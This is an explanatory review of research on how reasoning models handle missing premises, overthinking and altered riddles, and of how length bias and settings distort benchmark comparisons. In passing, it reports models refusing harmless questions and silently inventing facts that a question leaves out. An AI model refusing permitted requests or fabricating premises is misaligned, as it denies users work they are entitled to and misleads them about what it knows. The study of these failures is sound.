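In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared versions of Qwen3 before and after reinforcement learning. These models had already learned from example answers. The reinforcement learning used complete problems and rewarded only correct final answers.

| | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Qwen3-14B before | Qwen3-14B after |
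|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing-premise score | 22.8 | 8.7 | 29.2 | 5.3 |
| GSM8K | 83.7% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 94.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 37.1% | 64.6% | 43.3% | 69.2% |

The missing-premise score is based on 274 human-checked questions. It rises when a model's response requests the missing fact and falls when the response invents one. The training made both models much better at mathematics and much worse at these questions. Since each model started from a single checkpoint, this is better evidence about the cause than the comparison of four finished models. A model trained only on solvable problems is never rewarded for declining to answer, so the training does nothing to preserve that behavior. According to Hu and colleagues, other researchers have also found that reinforcement learning makes models less likely to decline.

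Tong and colleagues then replaced about 30% of the training problems with incomplete versions and rewarded five kinds of response differently. Applied to Kyle's book, with replies invented for illustration, the rewards are:

| Response | Example | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the fact | "What was the discount?" | 1.0 |
| Answers in terms of the unknown | "19.50 / (1 − d), where d is the discount" | 0.6 |
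| Declines | "There isn't enough information." | 0.3 |
| States an assumption and answers | "Assuming 25% off, $26" | −0.3 |
| Silently invents the fact | "$26" | −1.0 |

The 8-billion-parameter model's missing-premise score rose to 51.7. It scored 2.4 points lower on GSM8K and 0.4 lower on AIME than it did when trained on complete problems alone. Early in training it learned to decline, but it took longer to learn to ask for the missing fact or answer in terms of it. The test used the same five categories as the reward, which favours this method over others. This overlap doesn't affect the earlier drop from 22.8 to 8.7, because neither model in that comparison had trained on the categories.

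### Whether the pattern has weakened

Newer open models still show the problem. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary and reasoning versions of six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K and a broader collection that included questions with false premises or unknown answers. The reasoning versions were worse at declining than at answering, while the ordinary versions as a group were better at declining.

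The difference in length was smaller than in the 2025 study. Four reasoning models averaged 1,261 reasoning tokens on unanswerable questions and 1,055 on answerable ones, a gap of about 20%. The prompt included a warning that information might be missing and an instruction to stop reasoning as soon as possible in that case. The questions were also more varied. Because of these differences, the smaller gap may have little to do with progress in the models.

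The team also gave 24 of the questions to people. The 83 people in the analysis took about equally long on answerable and unanswerable questions, and they recognised the unanswerable ones more reliably than the reasoning models did. The people had seen examples of both kinds first, though the models had been warned.

Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify the missing information. They therefore designed a reward that discourages whatever comes after that point:

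reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × correct − 0.5 × (n − k) / n

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that identifies the missing information. Suppose a model identifies the missing information in sentence 10 and correctly declines to answer. Its reward is 0.92 if it stops at sentence 12 and 0.63 if it continues to sentence 40.

With this reward, reasoning on unanswerable questions fell from 1,261 tokens to 591, and accuracy on answerable ones fell by 3 points. A simple length penalty cut the reasoning to 243 tokens but lowered accuracy by 9 points. A third reward depended only on whether the model answered or declined correctly. It taught the models to decline more often, but they still used 1,170 tokens. This again suggests that developers have to correct the two habits separately.

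All these 2026 results come from open models of modest size, so they don't show how today's leading commercial models handle missing premises. The closest evidence is SaliTrap, where Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 usually, but not always, declined an impossible task when they noticed the flaw early. An impossible task is different from an incomplete one, but the step from noticing to declining is similar. If the SaliTrap result also applies to missing premises, the problem was smaller in the best models by 2026 but hadn't disappeared.

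### Thinking about questions that need no thought

On a very easy question, anything a model writes after it could have given the answer is wasted. Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, tested 14 open models on simple arithmetic, dates, logic puzzles and factual questions. Several can run with thinking on or off, which allows a comparison within one model. The table gives results for the largest of these, Qwen3-235B-A22B. The last column divides the extra words by the gain in accuracy.

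| Questions | Accuracy, off | Accuracy, on | Words, off | Words, on | Extra words per additional correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest arithmetic | 97.4% | 100.0% | 47 | 320 | 10,700 |
| GSM8K | 74.8% | 91.5% | 118 | 1,022 | 5,400 |
| Dates, level 1 | 95.9% | 99.4% | 71 | 261 | 5,400 |
| Dates, level 2 | 95.5% | 97.6% | 114 | 680 | 27,100 |
| Dates, level 3 | 32.2% | 52.5% | 309 | 2,486 | 10,700 |
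| Dates, level 5 | 8.7% | 45.4% | 324 | 3,336 | 8,200 |

Thinking made the answers four to ten times as long. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it helps only in a narrow middle range of difficulty, because it is unnecessary on trivial questions and ineffective on questions beyond a model's abilities. The figures support the claim about trivial questions better than the claim about hard ones. On the hardest date questions, which involve counting days across many years, thinking raised accuracy by 37 points, the largest gain in the table, though more than half of the answers were still wrong.

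To find out what the models do with the extra words, the team split the reasoning of four large models into passages that each proposed an answer. They found two main patterns. In the "Explorer" pattern, the model may reach the correct answer early but keeps trying alternatives. In "Late Landing", it works towards one answer and reaches it near the end. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the waste to too much verification and exploration. This explanation fits the Explorer pattern better, since a model in the Late Landing pattern may have needed the earlier steps.

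The correct answer is often available before any reasoning at all. Caldarella and colleagues found this in models that answer questions about images. Their results for one model, R1-VL, show how much the value of reasoning depends on the test:

| | AI2D (science diagrams) | MathVerse (mathematics with diagrams) |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 79.6% | 26.2% |
| Normal reasoning | 80.3% | 52.8% |
| Stopping at the first correct answer | 88.1% | 68.5% |

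On the diagrams, reasoning raised accuracy by less than one point, and in 7.8% of cases the model reached a correct answer but didn't give it as its final answer. On MathVerse, reasoning doubled accuracy, but the same thing still happened in about 16% of cases. Some of those early correct answers were probably lucky guesses. The last row requires an answer key.

Caldarella and colleagues also classified 4,842 cases in which a model had abandoned a correct answer. Most involved faulty logic or a new misreading of the image, and few involved arithmetic. Methods that stop reasoning early cut harmless extra reasoning by up to half but did not reduce the loss of correct answers. A method that stops reasoning at a certain length or level of confidence can still stop it after the model has abandoned the correct answer. The team found similar losses in text-only models, where a misread image can't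 be the cause.

Much of the other checking doesn't change the answer. Hu and colleagues describe research in which reflection mostly confirmed the first answer, but training on examples that contained reflection made the first answer more accurate. Developers who remove all reflection from the training examples to save tokens could therefore lose accuracy.

### Altered riddles

An altered version of a famous riddle may be just as easy, but a model that gives the famous answer will get it wrong. In one riddle used by Fascendini and colleagues, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The usual solution is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, the day after he arrived, so there is no puzzle to solve.

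A judge model classified each answer by whether it took the question literally or looked for a trick. The shares in the table are statistical estimates.

| | Looked for a trick in genuine riddles | Looked for a trick in altered ones | Accuracy on altered ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.6% | 3.4% | 86.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.8% | 37.3% | 57.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.8% | 68.4% | 43.3% |
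| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 77.8% | 34.6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always changed its approach when the wording changed. Claude Opus 4.6 usually didn't, and it did worse than Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company.

Across all nine models, 90.8% of the errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick. This category includes both reciting the horse's name and making up a new trick, so the figure doesn't show how many errors came from memory and how many from misplaced suspicion. When a model's recall of the original riddle in the memorisation test was one standard deviation better, its odds of solving the altered version were 24% lower, so memory seems to cause some of the errors.

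Mukhopadhyay and colleagues had already found models from 2024 and 2025 that gave the original solutions to altered puzzles. The 2026 results show that some leading models still did this, but the two studies used different riddles, so comparing them can't show whether the problem became rarer. The 2026 results also don't cover extended reasoning, which would give a model more chances to reread the wording but also to find a trick that isn't there.

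### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. One way to produce this effect is to add irrelevant details, called distractors. An invented example is "You have a pen and a pencil, and there is a 40% chance that the pen is blue. How many things do you have?" The answer is two, but the percentage may prompt an unnecessary calculation.

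Gema and colleagues found that Claude models became more distracted by irrelevant details as they reasoned for longer. OpenAI's o-series models resisted the distractors but relied too heavily on how a problem was framed, a mistake similar to reciting a familiar riddle. Two models could therefore lose the same number of points from longer reasoning but need different corrections. The study also found that longer reasoning could draw models away from sensible initial assumptions towards misleading correlations, and that all the models had trouble staying focused on complex deductions.

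*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* used tasks designed to bring out such failures. It reports that accuracy on standard arithmetic tests stayed high with longer reasoning. The study shows that more reasoning can hurt, but not how often it does in ordinary use. The models it tested, which included Claude Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, are also well behind current ones.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) generated five answers to each question on more ordinary tasks, sorted them by length and compared their accuracy. Without distractors (misleading material added to the input), longer answers were less accurate on two tests and more accurate on two others. With distractors, they were less accurate on every test and for every model. But an answer may be long because the model was already confused, so this is weaker evidence that length causes mistakes than an experiment that sets length in advance.

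### The case for checking anyway

A model that checks its work may waste tokens on easy questions because checking helps it with hard ones. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that models can solve harder problems when they use more computation at answer time, and the results for difficult dates and for MathVerse are consistent with this. The waste is also easiest to see afterwards. On GSM8K, Qwen3-235B-A22B was right about three-quarters of the time without thinking, but someone without the answer key couldn't have known which questions needed more work.

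This is a good defence of some checking, but models have some information in advance. Hu and colleagues report that reasoning models distinguish easy from hard problems in their early layers and adjust how much they reflect. Models still often write too much on simple problems, though, and beyond a certain difficulty they start to write less even when they have tokens left.

Checking an answer also requires something to check it against. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that extra computation works best when a reliable method can evaluate the results, and may otherwise just amplify mistakes. A model can check its answer to 17 × 24 by multiplying again, but nothing in the question about Kyle's discount would confirm or contradict a guess.

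The defence is therefore weakest for missing-premise questions, where the models often notice the gap early but keep going. Teaching them to stop there doesn't seem to harm their reasoning on other questions. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), training on missing-premise questions made two models' answers to hard mathematics problems shorter and less hesitant. The share of problems they solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 86.4% to 86.9% for a Qwen3 model and from 76.7% to 77.8% for a DeepSeek model. Those gains are too small to count as improvements, but the models showed no sign of having lost the ability to work through hard problems.

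## What benchmark scores leave out when models are compared

Training a model to stop when a question lacks a needed fact can greatly change its behaviour while barely changing its mathematics score. Tests that compare each answer with a key mostly ignore how the model reached the answer and how much it wrote. When people or models choose the better of two answers instead, length does affect the score, but its effect is mixed with the effect of quality.

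### When the longer answer wins

AlpacaEval, a popular test of chat models in 2024, gave a model 805 instructions and used a version of GPT-4 to compare each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The model's score was the share of comparisons it won. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested how much this score changed when they asked each model for as much detail as possible or for a concise answer that still contained everything necessary.

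| Model | Asked to be concise | No request | Asked for detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 9.4% | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |

Claude 2.1 and the older GPT-4 scored about the same when neither was asked for detail. A developer who asked only Claude for detail would have put it almost nine points ahead. Some of that gain may have been deserved, because a longer answer can include more useful facts. But a 41-point range in the baseline model's scores is hard to justify when the model itself hasn't changed.

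Human voters also tend to choose longer answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking based on votes by users of the company's chat app, who occasionally compare their current model's answer with another model's. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67% of the time. Answers that took longer to load also did better, perhaps because people saw the wait as a sign of careful thought. Extended thinking didn't raise a model's rank in the same way. Before any correction for style, Claude Opus 4.1 ranked joint second with and without it. Thinking helped on difficult prompts, but most prompts were fairly easy.

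### Setting the length difference to zero

Dubois and colleagues corrected AlpacaEval by first fitting a formula that predicts the judge's choices:

P(m beats b) = σ(θₘ − θ_b + φ × tanh((Lₘ − L_b) / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ)

Here m is the tested model and b is the baseline. The θ terms represent each model's general strength. In the middle term, L is the length of each answer, s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's choices for the tested model. Because tanh levels off, a huge difference in length counts for little more than a large one. The last term adjusts for the difficulty of instruction x, and σ turns the total into a probability.

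The next step is to set Lₘ equal to L_b, which removes the middle term, and recalculate the win rate. Suppose two models are equally good, φ is 1, and one model's answers are longer by s. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the wordier model wins σ(0.76) = 68% of comparisons. With the length difference set to zero, it wins σ(0) = 50%.

The correction made AlpacaEval much less sensitive to requests about length. The baseline's score now ranged from 41.9% to 51.6% depending on the request, instead of from 22.9% to 64.3%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places in the rankings. A version of Mistral tuned by the company Snorkel, which wrote longer answers than the baseline, lost eight places.

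The corrected ranking also agreed better with the one from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Only 38 models were on both lists, so the improvement could be due to chance. Voters may also have favoured longer answers.

Chatbot Arena's organisers, LMSYS, soon applied the same idea to those votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added a length term to the regression behind its ranking:

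length difference = (L_A − L_B) / (L_A + L_B)

This measures length in relative terms. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The team also included the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249 compared with 0.019 to 0.031 for the formatting features. If the team scaled each feature to a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of votes against an equally good rival. That is a modest advantage in a single vote, but it was enough to change many ranks:

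| Model | Rank before | Rank after controlling for style |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |

### What a length correction can remove

A length correction can also remove credit for useful detail. Suppose a user asks how to treat a burn. One answer says to hold it under cool water, and the other adds when to see a doctor. The second answer is longer and better. If such pairs are common, the regression attributes part of the value of the added advice to length, and the correction removes that part from the score. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of worked reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and more accurate.

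LMSYS's formula also uses one length coefficient for all models and prompts, so two answers of the same length get the same correction even if one is full of facts and the other is padded. Kapur and colleagues found that people clearly prefer the informative answer when length is equal, so the correction doesn't account for a difference that voters can see.

Developers could also exploit the correction for length. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and kept intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to short length. The altered GPT-4 won 3.7% of comparisons without correction, but a simple length correction raised its score to 25.9%. Adding a penalty on large length coefficients reduced the score to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure.

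### The Llama 4 version on the Arena

A developer can also train a model to have the style voters like. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. In the launch announcement, which Willison reproduces, Meta cited a score of 1417 on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), but the score was for "an experimental chat version" that differed from the downloadable one.

LMArena then tested the released version, which ranked 32nd according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena described the experimental version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version consistently gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent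 emoticons (The Decoder, 2025).

According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, readers were not told that the leaderboard result did not apply to the downloadable model. In Meta's defence, the rules did not specifically forbid customised models, and the name on the leaderboard included the word "Experimental".

Style seems to explain some of the experimental version's success. Later that month, Arena extended its style control to emojis and emotional tone, and the experimental version fell in the ranking while the more neutral Claude 3.7 rose. It is unknown how much of the gap between the two Llama versions came from length alone, because Meta may have changed other things.

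*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that the problem went beyond one company, because developers could test versions privately and publish only selected scores. The best of several scores tends to be too high even if the versions are equally good. If a company tests ten such versions and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest will be about 15 points too high on average. Arena disputed several of the paper's factual claims, including its figure for the share of open models on the leaderboard. Since September 2025, Arena has marked an anonymously tested model's score as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public release, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

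### How leaderboards handle style now

As of 2026, Arena, formerly LMArena, publishes its rankings for text, images, search and documents both with and without style control, so readers can see how much style control changes the results. In August 2025, it went back to the ranking without style control as the default for search, because style affected those votes differently from votes on ordinary chat. In May 2026, it began correcting for two other biases in votes collected during ongoing conversations, where users favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies.

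In July 2026, Arena added an optional ranking that combines votes with fact checks. Its main concern is that good style can hide errors, though it argues that rewarding style isn't wrong in itself, because a chat model has to communicate well. For a sample of comparisons, a program splits each answer into separate claims, and search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison. By default, these results count for 25% of the combined ranking and votes count for the rest.

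Answers in the text section contained five checkable claims on average, and 87% of them were true. If errors were independent, an answer with five claims would be completely correct half the time (0.87⁵ = 0.50), and one with ten claims only a quarter of the time. A longer answer can therefore look more thorough while being more likely to contain a mistake. But the method compares averages, so it doesn't penalise a longer answer for containing more errors if its error rate is the same. Arena found only a weak positive correlation between the models' factual scores and their popularity with voters.

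Automated judges are still in use. Arena's *Product Changelog* lists a ranking, added in July 2026, that uses reward models trained on millions of user preferences. These models could learn voters' preference for longer answers, as earlier reward models did, unless Arena corrects for it. The testing company Artificial Analysis reports length-adjusted scores on HealthBench, which grades replies to health questions against a list of criteria.

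### Two models that scored 61

Length affects a score less directly when a test checks only whether answers are correct. But equal scores can still hide differences that matter to users. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis combines several tests into a weighted average. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published in September, GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 61 at maximum effort:

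| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 61 | 61 |
| Output tokens per task, relative to Sol | 100% | about 90% |
| Price per million input tokens | $4 | $10 |
| Price per million output tokens | $20 | $50 |
| Cost per task, relative to Sol | 100% | 175% |
| Hallucination rate | 92% | 51% |

Astra used about 10% fewer output tokens, but each one cost 2.5 times as much. If output were the only expense, Astra would have cost 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25 times as much per task. It actually cost 1.75 times as much, so it must have saved money elsewhere, probably on input tokens, which an agent uses each time it rereads its earlier work.

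Artificial Analysis has usually defined the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly. On that definition, Sol's 92% means that when it didn't give the right answer, it almost always gave a wrong one instead of declining to answer. It doesn't mean that Sol got 92% of all questions wrong. When Astra didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about half the time. Someone who relies on a model for facts would probably notice this difference more than a few points on the index.

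The index shows little of this improvement because of how it weights its tests. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis gave avoiding hallucinations a weight of 4%. If the September version kept the June weights, Astra's 41-point improvement added only 0.04 × 41 = 1.6 points to its total. Astra also gained about 0.7 points from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, and 0.3 from more accurate factual answers. Losses on other tests cancelled these gains. Astra did worse on a test of professional tasks from 44 occupations, which had the largest weight, and lost two or three points on tests including those of customer support, scientific programming and long documents.

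On a separate index for coding agents, Astra scored two points higher than Sol at about the same cost and used a third as many tokens. The 10% saving on the Intelligence Index would therefore be a poor guide for someone choosing a coding agent.

### Scores from different conditions

Two scores from the same test can measure different things. Artificial Analysis limits models without a reasoning phase to 16,384 output tokens in most cases, but lets each reasoning model write as much as its developer allows. This is a reasonable way to measure each model's best performance, but it doesn't show which model would do better with the same number of tokens.

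Effort settings cause a similar problem. In October 2026, Arena added GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort and Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort to its search leaderboard on the same day. Arena includes the effort level in the models' names, but readers still can't tell from the ranking how much of the difference between the two models comes from effort.

A test's instructions can also affect the result. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* reproduces the system prompt used for every model in one coding comparison. It tells the model to "think carefully step by step" and promises a tip of $1 million for good work. Jo's experiments showed how much one model's answers can depend on its prompt, and the same prompt may affect another model differently. For agents, the surrounding software also matters. Arena tested 21 combinations of coding models and agent programs and found that the choice of program could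 change the cost significantly even when success rates were similar.

A token limit can decide which model looks better. In an invented example, two models try the same 100 questions, and an answer that reaches the limit counts as wrong. Of the answers they finish, Model A, which writes little, gets about 72% right, and Model B, which writes much more, gets over 90% right.

| Token limit | A finishes | A correct | B finishes | B correct |
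|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90 | 66 | 30 | 28 |
| 4,000 | 100 | 72 | 70 | 65 |
| 6,000 | 100 | 72 | 78 | 72 |
| 16,000 | 100 | 72 | 98 | 90 |

Model A scores higher with a limit of 4,000 tokens, and model B scores higher with a limit of 16,000. On a test with a limit of 6,000, they would appear equally capable. All of these results would be accurate, but none of them alone would be enough for a user to choose a model.

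To show how accuracy changes with token use, testers can run each model at several effort levels and plot its accuracy against the average number of tokens it used. This is fairer than cutting off long answers afterwards, because a model at low effort can choose a shorter method, while a model that reaches a limit just stops. Testers can also plot accuracy against cost or time, which may give a different result. On the Intelligence Index, no model matched GPT-6 Astra's scores with fewer tokens, but at a given cost per task Astra mostly scored lower than Sol.

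Artificial Analysis (2026) began publishing the average cost, time and tokens per task in June. At that time, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56 on the index and GPT-5.5 scored 55. Claude cost $1.78 and took 6.4 minutes per task, compared with $0.99 and 3.7 minutes for GPT-5.5. For many uses, these differences would matter more than one point on the index.

### Right once or right every time

Most tests report how often a model is right on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures whether models stay right when they answer the same simple question several times. Its 544 questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, come in groups of four similar versions. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

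If a model gets c of the six answers right, its single-try accuracy on that question is c/6. The chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right is

consistency = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. With five right answers out of six, single-try accuracy is 83%, but consistency is only 5/15 = 33%. To get the consistency of a group, Kelly and colleagues multiply the figures for its four questions, so the model has to be right 16 times in a row. These are some of the results at each model's highest tested effort:

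| Model | Single-try accuracy | Group consistency | Mean reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 204 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 9,852 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 382 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 2,951 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 5,162 |

Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6 Astra had the same single-try accuracy and similar consistency, but Gemini's reported reasoning token count was about 26 times as high. Differences in how companies count tokens are unlikely to explain all of that gap.

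Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on consistency. The gap widened largely because small error rates add up over 16 answers, but it also depends on how the errors are spread. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread evenly over all questions, its consistency would have been about 0.978¹⁶ = 70%. It reached 92.4% because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. A user can learn to avoid such questions more easily than occasional errors that could appear anywhere. Claude Opus 5.5 also lost 4.4 points of consistency because it sometimes refused harmless questions.

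The effort setting changed which model came first:

| Group consistency | Low effort | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 74.3% (14 tokens) | 92.4% (204 tokens) |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 86.8% (787 tokens) | 85.8% (9,852 tokens) |

At low effort, Gemini was ahead by 12.5 points. At the highest effort, GPT-6.2 Astra was ahead by 6.6, although the margins of error overlap. But "low" meant very different amounts of reasoning in the two models, and Gemini's reported token count at low effort was higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's at its highest. If the reported counts are roughly comparable, comparing the models at equal length would favour GPT-6.2 Astra, while comparing them at the same effort label could favour either. Gemini used over twelve times as many tokens at its highest setting as at low effort but scored no higher, which fits the definition of overthinking.

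More reasoning helped mainly with text. For another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, higher effort raised consistency from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers came from misreading a picture, and in 8% the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. Altered riddles and missing-premise questions are designed to test for these last two kinds of mistake.

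The test probably makes models look less reliable than they are in everyday use, because the team kept only questions that had caused at least one model to fail. It also doesn't show that models are less consistent than people, because nobody asked the human raters to repeat the questions. On a single attempt, individual raters got 90.8% of the original questions right, below the best models' single-attempt accuracy over the whole test.

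### The case for a single score

A single score is easy to understand, and most people choosing a model don't have time to read twenty numbers. Artificial Analysis says its index has limitations and may not suit every use, but considers it more useful for comparing language models than any other metric.

There is good evidence that simple scores track general capability. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the 18 models ranked in almost the same order by single-try accuracy as by the much stricter measure of consistency, with only two neighbouring pairs swapped. AlpacaEval had a rank correlation of 0.94 with human votes even before its length correction. A large gap in a broad score therefore usually means that one model is more capable. A single score is much less useful for choosing between models a point or two apart, where price, answer length and the way a model fails can easily matter more.

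### What a fair comparison reports

A fair comparison gives the settings along with the score. These include the exact version of each model, its effort level, the system prompt, the token limit and, for agents, the software that runs the model. Default settings are fine for learning what most users will experience.

A fuller comparison of models reports the lengths of the visible answer and the reasoning separately. The median length is useful alongside the average, since a few very long answers can raise the average a lot. The share of answers that reached the token limit shows whether a model answered wrongly or was cut off. Three or four effort levels are enough to plot a rough curve of how accuracy changes with effort.

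Repeated trials show how much of the difference between two models' scores could be luck. If a model gets 70% of 100 questions right in one run, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 points. Two models tested on separate sets of 100 questions would have to differ by about 13 points before chance was an unlikely explanation. Giving both models the same questions usually reduces this uncertainty, because neither gets an easier set. Asking each question several times shows which errors a model always makes and which it makes occasionally.

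Finally, a benchmark should pair each trick question with a version without the trick and report the error rate for both. Li and colleagues showed that scoring such pairs can change which model ranks first. If a test asks only how many of 17 sheep are left when all but nine die, a model that answers "nine" gets full marks, even if it also answers "nine" when nine die and eight are left.
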